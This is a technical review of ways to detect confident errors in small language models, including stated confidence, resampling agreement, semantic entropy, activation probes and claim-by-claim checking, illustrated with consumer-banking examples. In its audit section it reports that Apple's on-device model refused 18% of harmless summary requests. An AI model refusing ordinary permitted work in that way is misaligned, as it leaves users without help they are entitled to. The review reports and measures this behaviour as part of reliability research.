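Between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, larger models don't hedge more. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven models in this range on school science questions and on questions about common misconceptions. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards their stated confidence, which barely changed with size. The AUROC, which measures how well stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, stayed between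 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Gemma 3 12B got 89% of the science questions right, but its AUROC on them was only 0.51.

Developers often try to repair such figures by rescaling them. One method, temperature scaling, changes a stated confidence c to

new confidence = σ(logit(c) / T)

where logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), σ is the inverse of that function, and T is a number fitted to past answers. This T is separate from the sampling temperature. With T = 2, a stated 90% becomes 75%. With T = 100, it becomes 50.5%, and no value of T brings it below 50%. Gemma 3 1B got only 26% of the science questions right, so temperature scaling still left it with a calibration error of 26 points. Platt scaling adds a constant inside the brackets, σ(a · logit(c) + b), and reduced the error to 3 points. Both methods keep the answers in the same order, so the AUROC stayed at 0.52.

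Shen also looked for a cut-off that would keep the error rate below a chosen limit with 95% confidence, based on 200 marked questions per test. With a limit of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and test passed, two of them involving the 14-billion-parameter model. With a limit of 10%, none passed. Sample size is part of the reason, since supporting a 10% limit takes at least 29 answers even if all of them are correct. Cut-offs chosen on the science questions also failed on the misconception questions, where Llama 3.1 8B's error rate exceeded the 20% limit by almost 30 percentage points. A bank's cut-off for savings questions may therefore not work for pension questions.

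Overconfidence grows as questions get harder. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found that five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters got only 16–29% of a set of ten-option exam questions right, while their stated confidence averaged 60–78 percentage points above their accuracy. The models showed no such consistent overconfidence on easier tests. With one prompt wording, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence figure in fewer than 1% of its replies on two of the tests, so software that uses these figures needs a rule for missing ones.

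Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of difficulty more directly. They asked eleven models, most of them large, to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. The average stated chance was 34% for a margin of one year, where the true chance was about 10%, and 80.5% for a margin of 20 years, where the true chance was 92%. The overconfidence of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, grew almost point for point with difficulty, and the probabilities it stated were all multiples of 5%.

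The confidence figure a model states seems to depend more on the answer it has already given than on whether that answer is true. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reached this conclusion for Qwen2.5-3B by replacing the model's wrong answers with true and false alternatives and tracing how the figure changed.

### Asking the same question several times

Resampling agreement doesn't rely on the model's rating of itself. The procedure has four steps:

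1. Sample k answers to the question independently, with the temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Divide the size of the largest group by k. The result is the agreement.
4. If the agreement reaches a threshold, send the customer an answer from the largest group. Otherwise, abstain.

Grouping is easy when the answers are figures. For sentences, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if a second language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. The second model compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, so five answers take four to ten comparisons, each in both directions.

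In a constructed example, a model answers two banking questions five times each, with a threshold of 80%. The first customer owes £3,000 on a credit card that charges 2% a month, pays £100 a month and asks how long it will take to clear the debt. The second wants to borrow £10,000 for three years and asks whether a loan at a 5% flat rate is cheaper than one with an APR of 6%.

| Sample | Months to clear the card | Cheaper loan |
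|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 5% flat |
| 2 | 47 | 5% flat |
| 3 | 30 | 5% flat |
| 4 | 47 | 5% flat |
| 5 | 75 | 5% flat |
| Agreement | 40% | 100% |
| Result | Abstain | Send |

The first answer should be 47 months, because −ln(1 − 0.02 × 3,000 / 100) / ln 1.02 is 46.3. The wrong answers come from ignoring interest (30), adding only one year's interest at 24% (38), and charging £60 of interest every month as if the debt never shrank (75). Without resampling, the customer would have received the first sample and expected to clear the debt nine months too soon. The check prevents that, but it also withholds the correct answer.

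All five answers to the second question are wrong. As in the earlier example, the flat-rate loan costs £1,500 in interest, while the loan with the 6% APR costs about £926. Every sample compares the 5% flat rate directly with the 6% APR, so the mistake passes the check and costs the customer about £574. Taking more samples or requiring full agreement wouldn't help.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread across all the groups:

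SE = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c. The result is 0 when all the answers agree and ln 5, or 1.61, when five answers all differ. It is 1.33 for the card question and 0 for the loan question. Unlike agreement, it depends on how the minority answers divide. A split of three and two scores 0.67, and a split of three, one and one scores 0.95, although agreement is 60% for both. The original version weights each answer by its token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting answers works about as well, so the method can be used when only the text of the answers is available.

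Calculating entropy over sampled answers grouped by meaning gave an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 without the grouping. The tests used ten samples per question on trivia, biomedical and arithmetic questions, and models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The method worked about as well on the smaller models as on the larger ones. Overly strict grouping caused some false alarms, for example when answers giving "1998" and "1 October 1998" were put in separate groups. The same could happen if a banking assistant answered "£120,000" in one sample and "£120,000 per person, per bank" in another.

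Long explanations take much more computation to check than short answers. Two sampled explanations may cover different points without contradicting each other, so Farquhar and colleagues split a text into claims, generate questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers to each question. An explanation with four claims and two questions per claim would need 24 extra answers, which is a lot of computation for a phone.

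### The audit of Apple's on-device model

In August 2026, Pandey and colleagues compared most of these signals on the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple makes available to app developers. They didn't record the operating system version, so it isn't clear which release of the model they tested.

On factual questions, the stated confidence of Apple's model averaged 98.8%, with an AUROC of 0.47. About 68% of its answers were wrong and had a stated confidence of at least 80%. Three other small models had similar AUROCs, between 0.47 and 0.52. The grader required an exact match with the reference answer after tidying the text, which probably counted some correct answers as wrong.

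The model confidently answered 69% of the 110 false-premise questions and either declined to answer the rest or challenged their premise. It declined fewer than 1% of 150 answerable questions, so general caution doesn't explain those refusals. However, it also refused 18% of 310 harmless requests for summaries, and Apple's more permissive setting made no difference. The other models refused none of the summary requests.

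Pandey and colleagues then looked for visible differences between right and wrong answers. They took 3,019 short answers with high stated confidence, of which 858 were right, and measured 15 features of each, including length, readability, hedging and specific detail. A classifier trained on these features separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.55. For the other models, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.64 for Ministral 3B. They describe the Apple model's errors as the hardest to spot, but by these figures Gemma's were at least as hard.

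They compared the cost and usefulness of the signals on separate sets of trivia and arithmetic problems, which the model answered in free text:

| Signal | Extra cost | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging relative to self-checking phrases | None | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Length | None | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five samples | About five times the computing | 0.75 | 0.79 |

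Finally, they built a wrapper, a piece of software around the model that takes five samples and abstains when they disagree too much. They chose the threshold on separate questions and tested the wrapper on 103 factual ones. Confident errors fell from 57.3% of all questions to 4.9%, and the accuracy of the answers shown rose from 42.7% to 82.8%. But the wrapper answered only 28.2% of the questions. The percentages correspond to these counts:

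| | One answer | Five-sample wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers shown | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong answers shown | 59 | 5 |
| Questions not answered | 0 | 74 |

Withholding 74 answers at random would have left about 12 right and 17 wrong, so agreement clearly helps separate right answers from wrong ones. But filtering by agreement also removed 20 correct answers, and about one in six of the answers shown was still wrong. With only 29 answers shown, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 65% to 92%.

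On 76 false-premise questions, the wrapper cut confident errors from 57 to 2. Invented answers tend to change from sample to sample, which makes them easy to catch by comparing samples. Some of the improvement must also come from the wrapper declining most questions of any kind. Declining is less helpful than correcting the premise, because a customer who asks when their fixed rate will fall still doesn't learn that it won't.

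None of the test sets was about finance. Agreement will probably be a better signal than stated confidence for money questions too, but the coverage could be very different. A model might answer most questions about what an interest rate is and hardly any about a particular bank's fees. Running five samples takes longer and uses more battery than running one. A phone can process some of them in parallel, and an app can reserve the check for questions where a mistake would be expensive.

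### A yes-or-no question instead of a number

A paper from September 2026 reaches a more favourable conclusion about small models' ability to assess their own answers. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tested five models on general-knowledge, academic and medical questions. Their simplest method shows the model its own answer in a new prompt and asks whether the answer is "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", with A for yes and B for no. The software ignores the letter the model would write and uses the probabilities of the two letters:

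confidence = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

Eight other methods sample four answers and score them in different ways, for example by likelihood or by having the model choose among them. The table gives the range across the three question sets. The accuracy column is for the single yes-or-no method.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, single yes-or-no question | AUROC, best of nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42–65% | 0.62–0.71 | 0.62–0.71 |
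| GPT-OSS-120B | 40–60% | 0.50–0.51 | 0.65–0.74 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 31–61% | 0.66–0.73 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19–48% | 0.67–0.71 | 0.70–0.73 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 20–36% | 0.57–0.67 | 0.62–0.74 |

The paper's main comparison uses the last column, which is too generous because it reports the best method for each model and test, chosen after the results were known. The result holds up reasonably well without that choice. With the single yes-or-no question, the three small models ranked their answers better than GPT-4.1 did in eight of nine comparisons. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the result doesn't show that small models match the best current ones.

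The two studies probably disagree in large part because they obtain confidence differently. Apple's model wrote a number, and nearly every number was close to 99, so most right and wrong answers tied. A probability preserves smaller differences. Two answers might both state "99%" in the text, while the probability of "yes" is 0.97 for one and 0.62 for the other. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) also notes that the spread of token probabilities from a single answer separates right from wrong much better than stated confidence does. Rewording the request for a number doesn't seem to be enough. When Shen tried a second wording on three models, the AUROC stayed between 0.54 and 0.58.

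The studies also scored answers differently. Kapikiran and colleagues used an AI judge that accepts different wordings of the right answer. The Apple audit's exact-match rule would mark some of those wordings wrong, and random marking errors push any signal's AUROC towards 0.5. The questions and most of the models also differed. The closest overlap is Ministral 3B, for which stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 in the Apple audit and the yes-or-no question had 0.57–0.67 in the other study, although the two may have used different releases. Neither study applied both methods to the same answers, so the effect of each difference is unknown.

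A bank that runs its own model can add the yes-or-no question with only one short extra pass. An app built on Apple's model can't use it because the interface doesn't provide token probabilities. Good ranking also doesn't add knowledge. With its best-ranking method, Ministral got only 189 of 1,000 medical questions right.

### Errors that repeat

The flat-rate answer is what Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 samples and the greedy answer all gave the same wrong answer in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy separated right answers from other errors with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.92 on two sets of questions, but the AUROCs for self-consistent errors were 0.46 and 0.52. The definition nearly guarantees this drop, because it selects errors on which the samples agree.

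Tan and colleagues found that as models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied across repeated samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about as common or increased slightly. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) reports that 15–23% of the unanimous answers from three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters were wrong on questions about company filings.

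Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two large models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions from financial analysts' exams and company filings. They measured agreement mostly across altered versions of each question, such as paraphrases and translations. About 60% of the errors had an agreement score of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. Keeping only the high-agreement answers would have reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. By contrast, the wrapper in the Apple audit withheld 54 of 59 wrong answers. A small model probably makes more unstable errors, which agreement checks can detect, but the Apple wrapper also withheld far more answers.

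Althoubi compared Qwen3 8B and 32B with reasoning mode on and off, using the same parameters, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. With reasoning on, matches rose for the 8B model from 38% to 51% on a set of mathematics problems and from 60% to 75% on ten-option exam questions. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, by a factor of 2.7 on average across both sizes. A bank that turns on reasoning should therefore expect fewer errors in total, but comparing repeated answers will be less effective at catching those that remain.

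Combining sample agreement with other signals hasn't helped much. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to samples that looked more certain, across eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain majority vote.

A second model can catch some repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But Zhang and colleagues found that their two models were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 items, compared with about 45 expected if their mistakes were independent. Most of their questions were multiple-choice, which leaves few wrong options and may explain part of the overlap. For a bank, the benefit probably depends on what caused the mistake. A second model might treat the flat rate correctly, but two models trained on the same old web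 pages could both give £85,000 as the deposit protection limit.

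## Signals inside the model: token probabilities and activation probes

When a model repeats the same mistake in every sample, comparing its answers can't reveal the error. A bank that runs its own model can also examine the calculations behind a single answer. The model already computes token probabilities as it generates the answer, so using them takes no extra run. Asking the model whether its answer is true takes one more pass. A probe, which is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, adds almost no computing but must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

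### Token probabilities and true-or-false assessment

Software usually works with the logarithm of a token's probability, which is 0 for a certain token and falls further below zero as the token becomes less likely. The average over the n tokens of an answer is

mean log-probability = (1 / n) × Σ_t ln p_t

Averaging log-probabilities across an answer can hide a low probability on the token that matters most. In a ten-token answer to the 2% loan question, "24" might have a probability of 0.60 and the other nine tokens 0.99 each. The mean log-probability would be −0.06, which corresponds to 94% per token. The minimum would be −0.51, the value for "24", which makes the doubtful figure easier to detect.

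A model's settings can also change what a high answer log-probability indicates. Althoubi found that, with the same parameters, it can indicate a correct answer when reasoning mode is off and a wrong answer when reasoning mode is on.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the true-or-false assessment, usually called P(True). The method works like the yes-or-no question in the previous section, but uses the words "True" and "False" instead of the letters A and B.

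### How a linear probe works

As a model processes a token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the token in its context. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers per token. Wang trained probes on these numbers in four steps:

1. Have the model answer several thousand questions, and grade each answer right or wrong.
2. Save the activations from the layer two-thirds of the way through the model, which is layer 21 in Llama.
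3. Average them over all n tokens of the answer, including the written working: h̄ = (1 / n) × Σ_t h_t.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which chooses weights w and a constant b so that right answers score close to 1 and wrong ones close to 0.

The score for a new answer is

probe score = σ(w · h̄ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The dot means multiplying each average activation by its weight and adding the results. In a toy model with two activations averaging 1.2 and −0.4, weights of 1.5 and 2, and a constant of −0.3, the sum is 1.8 − 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the score is 0.67. The probe is called linear because it uses only this weighted sum. The probe uses activations the model already computes, so it needs no extra pass.

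### Unanimous wrong answers about company filings

In July 2026, Wang tested Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on two sets of questions about company accounts. The larger set is *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Eleven hired finance professionals wrote its 8,281 questions, such as "What was the net change in tax positions in 2014?", from large US companies' earnings reports. Other finance professionals got 91% of a sample right, and crowd workers got 51%. The second set, *TAT-QA* (2021), covers tables and accompanying text from 182 financial reports. Wang used about 6,100 FinQA questions and 1,138 TAT-QA questions with single numbers as answers.

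Each model received an excerpt from the filing, reasoned step by step and gave a number. Wang graded this greedy answer by program. If p is the model's number and g the reference, the answer counts as right when

|p · s − g| / |g| ≤ 0.02

for at least one s out of 1, 100, 0.01, 1,000 and 0.001. These factors allow for percentages written as decimals and thousands written as millions. With a reference of 0.268, the rule accepts 26.8 and 26.5 but rejects 24 and −26.8.

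This rule is too lenient for customers' questions. It would accept £10,470.42 for £10,407.42, the digit swap in the earlier savings example, and £1,200 for the £120,000 deposit protection limit. In Wang's data, matches that depended on a doubtful choice of units made up only about 1% of FinQA answers, and counting them as errors didn't meaningfully reduce the probe's lead. Wang estimates that 4–6% of the grades are wrong.

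Wang then sampled eight more answers to measure resampling agreement, and called an answer confident if all eight matched the greedy one under the same rule. The FinQA results were:

| Model | Right, all answers | Unanimous | Wrong among unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 70% | 82% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 36% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68% | 72% | 20% |

Llama was the least accurate model overall, but its unanimous answers were correct more often than any other model's. A bank that showed only unanimous answers would answer 36% of questions with Llama and get 85% of those right, compared with 82% and 77% with Qwen.

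The next table shows how well each signal separated right from wrong answers among the unanimous ones. The "best output signal" is the best of P(True) and three token-probability scores. The middle column is for a probe that reads the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything.

| Questions and model | Best output signal | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
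|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3 8B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| FinQA, Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3 8B | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| TAT-QA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| TAT-QA, Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Across both datasets, the probe's AUROC was 0.68–0.77, against 0.55–0.63 for the best output signal. On FinQA, the probe led by 0.13 to 0.15, and all three 95% intervals excluded zero. On TAT-QA, each model had only 44 to 74 unanimous wrong answers to test on, and two of the three intervals included zero.

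Selecting only unanimous answers puts the output signals at a disadvantage because it removes most of the visible uncertainty they rely on. Over all FinQA answers, the probe scored 0.76–0.79 and P(True) scored 0.66–0.70. For Llama, agreement among the eight samples scored 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the probe, but it required eight extra answers per question. A probe is most useful for a model like Qwen, which usually repeats its answer whether it is right or wrong.

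### Why a random model scores 0.63

A probe can score above chance without detecting anything the model has learned. To measure this, Wang trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3 8B with random parameters in place of the learned ones. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.625, which Wang attributes to surface features of the text.

A random network scrambles the same text in the same way every time, so each token still produces its own distinctive numbers. The average of these numbers over an answer roughly reflects how often each word appears in it. If answers that mention an "average" are wrong more often than answers that mention a "total", the logistic regression can learn to give every answer containing "average" a lower score, without any information about whether a particular calculation is right.

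Wang therefore compares the probes with 0.63 instead of 0.5. This puts the gain among unanimous FinQA answers at about 0.14 for Qwen and 0.08 for Llama. These gains may be overstated, because the random-model test used only 800 questions and wasn't limited to unanimous answers. On the full FinQA set, probes on the trained models' input layer, which represents each token without its context, scored 0.67–0.70 over all answers. Much of the probes' success probably comes from the wording and type of question, which are useful cues for a bank as long as its customers keep asking the same kinds of question.

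Other checks support the result. Probes trained on shuffled grades scored about 0.5, the level expected by chance. Wang never tested a probe on questions about a document it had been trained on. Splitting the questions without regard to document would have raised the AUROC by up to 0.03. Removing answers in which the model declined to give a figure changed the probe's lead by only about 0.01.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) also found in *Masked by Consensus* that probes rely heavily on the question. They gave questions to models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and used one model's activations to predict whether another would answer correctly. This usually worked about as well as using the answering model's own activations, because both models were right or both were wrong on 75–80% of questions. When only one of the two was right, a model's own activations gave better predictions for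 factual questions but not for mathematics. A probe used on a loan calculation may therefore mostly detect that the question is hard.

### Which errors the probe finds

Wang sorted the unanimous wrong answers on FinQA by comparing the model's working with the reference calculation. The three main types were:

| Error | Share of unanimous errors | AUROC, probe | AUROC, output signals combined |
|---|---|---|---|
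| Computation: right figures, wrong operation or arithmetic | 38–53% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Selection: a needed figure missing from the working | 27–38% | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Sign: right size, wrong direction | 11–12% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |

The probe's advantage was largest for computation and sign errors. In consumer finance, a computation error might be giving a loan's flat rate as its APR. The output signals barely beat chance at detecting computation and sign errors, perhaps because a model that starts with the wrong method still applies it with high confidence. They were somewhat better at detecting selection errors, such as using the figure for the wrong year.

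Wang also ranked all FinQA answers from most to least suspicious and counted the errors a reviewer would find in the top 20%:

| Model | Random choice | P(True) | Output signals combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 20% | 37% | 38% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 36% | 38% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20% | 32% | 38% | 44% |

For Qwen, the probe caught 45% of all errors, so more than half would still reach customers. The gap between the probe and P(True) was larger for unanimous errors, of which the probe caught 40% and P(True) caught 23%. For Llama, combining the output signals worked as well as the probe over all errors, but that combination also needs graded answers for training.

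### Probes on factual recall

The filing excerpts in Wang's test contain the figures the model needs, but a model answering a customer's question about an ISA allowance has to rely on its memory unless the bank supplies a text. Published probe scores for factual questions are often much higher than Wang's, but some come from easier tests. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90–1.00 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits. The models read right and wrong answers supplied with the test sets rather than writing their own.

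The true and false answers supplied with a test set can also differ in style. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared answer texts on one of the same test sets, HaluEval, without using any model's activations, and reached 0.98. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote its own answers to those questions, the AUROC of one kind of probe fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

Three studies give a better idea of what to expect because they tested answers that small models wrote. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read activations at the end of the question. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained probes to detect whether the word was accurate. They paired correct and incorrect answers with each word in equal numbers, so a probe couldn't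 succeed using answer length or style alone. Tan and colleagues tested probes on self-consistent errors, which resampling misses.

| Study | Parameters | AUROC, same question set | AUROC, other factual sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | 7–8 billion | 0.73–0.80 | 0.59–0.88 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | 2–3 billion | 0.69–0.76 | 0.57–0.74 |
| Tan and colleagues, self-consistent errors | 7–8 billion | 0.79–0.86 | 0.73–0.77 |

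Tan and colleagues studied self-consistent errors, the closest parallel to Wang's unanimous answers. On these errors, token probability scored 0.46–0.63 and P(True) 0.62–0.75, so the probe's advantage isn't confined to calculations. Adding a second probe, which used Qwen2.5 14B's activations as it processed the answer, raised the scores on the same question set to 0.84–0.91. A bank using this method would have to run Qwen2.5 14B on every answer it checked.

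P(True) sometimes outperforms probes. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) reports scores of 0.72–0.84 for P(True) and 0.58–0.72 for a probe on a recall task in English and Chinese. P(True) also needs no graded answers, so a bank should probably try it first.

Probes can miss errors on familiar subjects. Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, even though Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe scored the question among the most likely to be answered correctly. A probe could also miss an outdated deposit protection limit, since the subject is familiar and the old figure was once correct, but none of these studies tested outdated facts.

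### Using a probe on customers' questions

A probe trained on one kind of question often fails on another. FinQA and TAT-QA both ask about company accounts, but when Wang's probes were trained on one and tested on the other, their AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, which usually left them worse than the output signals. Probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia scored only 0.53–0.60 on arithmetic word problems.

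*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar loss in Qwen2.5 3B. In one problem, the model used 30 instead of 7 for the days in a week and rated its confidence 5 out of 5. A probe trained on mathematics gave the answer an error score of 0.93 out of 1, but such probes scored only 0.54–0.55 at detecting errors on school science questions. Earlier, in *Dissecting the Ledger*, Mirajkar (2025) trained a probe on invented questions about revenue and costs, and it transferred almost perfectly to invented questions about share prices. But both sets came from templates, so they were much more alike than real customers' questions are. A bank would need to test its probe separately on savings, loans and pensions.

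Changing the prompt can also make a probe less accurate. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked two models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, to give a short explanation before the answer. This generally made probes less accurate, even though the answers were no worse. Most banking assistants give explanations, so a probe trained on answers without them may do worse in practice.

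Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 graded answers were enough to train a useful linear probe on Qwen3 8B, and that more answers improved it only modestly. Probes trained on an AI judge's grades did better than those trained on word-matching scores. But the training set has to include wrong answers, and if an assistant has a 6% error rate, an expert would have to grade about 1,700 of its answers to find 100 errors. A bank could collect errors faster by asking harder questions, but it might then train the probe on the wrong kind of error.

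A probe also needs direct access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial services. *InterpDetect* gets around this by running financial answers written by GPT-4.1-mini through Qwen3 0.6B. A classifier then uses the small model's internal signals to flag claims that don't match the supplied documents. It reports strong results, but on RAGTruth, a set of answers also written from supplied text and marked by human experts, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's two main probes scored about 0.47 with Llama 3.3 70B, no better than chance.

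## Checking an answer against a trusted text

When a bank's own terms contain the answer, the bank can compare each statement in a reply with those terms before the customer sees it, without relying on signals from the model. This check is still needed when the model is given the terms before it writes. Vectara, an AI company, ranks models by how often their summaries of supplied documents contain hallucinations. In October 2026, the rates for the latest models from four leading developers ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%, according to *GauntletScore* (2026).

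### How claim-by-claim checking works

Suppose a customer asks about a bank's Easy Saver account, and the assistant replies: "The Easy Saver pays 3.5% a year. The bank adds the interest on 1 April. You can take money out at any time without a charge. You can also open the account jointly." The check has four steps:

1. Split the reply into claims, as graders do when they measure error rates.
2. Search the bank's terms for the passages closest to each claim.
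3. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or not covered by those passages.
4. Keep the supported claims, correct or block the contradicted ones, and remove the uncovered ones or refer the customer to staff.

| Claim | Passage in the terms | Label | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Easy Saver pays 3.5% a year | "The interest rate is 2.5% a year." | Contradicted | Change to 2.5% |
| The bank adds the interest on 1 April | "We add interest every year on 1 April." | Supported | Keep |
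| Customers can withdraw at any time without a charge | "You can withdraw at any time. We make no charge." | Supported | Keep |
| Two people can open the account jointly | None found | Not covered | Remove and refer to staff |

A customer with £12,000 who believed the first claim would expect £420 in interest a year instead of £300. The fourth claim may well be true, since "not covered" means only that the search found nothing, perhaps because it missed the right passage. If a bank treated uncovered claims as supported, it would let a false claim through whenever the search missed the passage that contradicts it.

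The labelling step often uses an entailment model, which classifies one text as implying another, contradicting it or doing neither. Such a model can be much smaller than the assistant. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, use a compact one and flag the whole answer if the model labels even one claim as contradicted with high confidence. Requiring high confidence helps because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of claims. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of true claims would flag 1 − 0.95^4, or 19%, of replies containing four true claims.

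Calculated figures need a further step, because the terms may give a rate but not the resulting payment. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a checker for answers about company filings, built around an 8-billion-parameter model. For a calculated figure, the checker picks a formula from a library of 47, finds the inputs in the document's tables and repeats the calculation, allowing a difference of 0.5%. A bank would need its own formulas for loans and savings. It would also need tighter tolerances, because 0.5% of a £10,407 savings balance is £52, about an eighth of a year's interest at 4%.

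Guo and colleagues tested the checker on 1,200 answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, in which three finance experts had marked the individual claims. It caught 90% of the bad claims, and 93% of the claims it flagged were bad. But it caught only 71% of wrong values that were within 5% of the right one, as 2.6% would be for a savings rate of 2.5%. Words such as "approximately" caused about half of the false alarms.

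Correcting a claim can also introduce a new error, as it did in 4.1% of 300 rewritten claims. If such errors are independent, an answer with two rewritten claims has an 8% chance of containing at least one. The system therefore rewrites the whole answer when three or more claims fail, and it has a mode that removes failed claims instead of rewriting them. For a savings rate, a bank could avoid this risk by having ordinary software copy the figure from the terms.

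### Training small models on inserted errors

Training a checker to correct answers requires many wrong answers with the exact error marked, and experts are slow to produce them. For *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) instead had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemma 2 9B insert errors of six defined types into correct answers to FinQA and TAT-QA questions, with more errors in longer answers. In one example, a model changed a bond's due date from September 2018 to August 2008 and added the claim that the proceeds had funded "confidential environmental initiatives".

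Each error had a tag naming its type, and each replacement also kept the original wording. Tan, Huang and Wu discarded answers whose original text they couldn't recover from the tags. Removing the tags produced the damaged answer that the model read in training. The target output was the same answer with every error labelled and, where possible, corrected.

They fine-tuned four models on up to 36,000 examples. Phi-4-mini has about 4 billion parameters. Phi-4 has 14 billion, slightly too many to count as a small model here. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of errors flagged):

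F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Inserted error | Share of errors in training data | OpenAI o3 | Phi-4-mini | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date or period | 30.8% | 83.8 | 66.2 | 93.3 |
| Wrong number | 20.0% | 52.2 | 51.1 | 86.0 |
| Sentence the document contradicts | 18.6% | 29.4 | 84.1 | 94.3 |
| Wrong name | 13.6% | 63.8 | 40.0 | 92.1 |
| Sentence the document can't confirm | 9.2% | 78.9 | 76.2 | 94.5 |
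| Wrong relationship, such as "decreased" for "increased" | 7.7% | 46.6 | 40.6 | 88.1 |
| All types together | | 71.9 | 72.0 | 93.8 |
| Whether the answer contains any error | | 90.3 | 88.3 | 97.5 |

Phi-4-mini matched o3 overall because it was much better at labelling contradicted sentences. But it was slightly worse on numbers and much worse on dates, both of which a bank's assistant needs to get right.

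The comparison also favoured the fine-tuned models because they had trained on errors made in the same way as those in the test, while o3 had only definitions and one worked example. o3's instructions also first described the passage as one "with factual errors", which may have encouraged false alarms. OpenAI removed o3 from ChatGPT in August 2026 (Park, 2026, *OpenAI Retired o3 From ChatGPT Today*) and will shut down developers' access on 11 December 2026. It recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement, and beating o3 doesn't show that a fine-tuned Phi-4 would beat that model.

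The small models were worse at correcting errors than at finding them. Three AI judges scored how well the answers matched the documents. The damaged answers scored 40–44 out of 100. Phi-4-mini's corrections raised the scores to 69–78, Phi-4's to 85–91, and o3's to 90–95. A bank with a 4-billion-parameter checker should probably block a suspect answer instead of letting the checker rewrite it.

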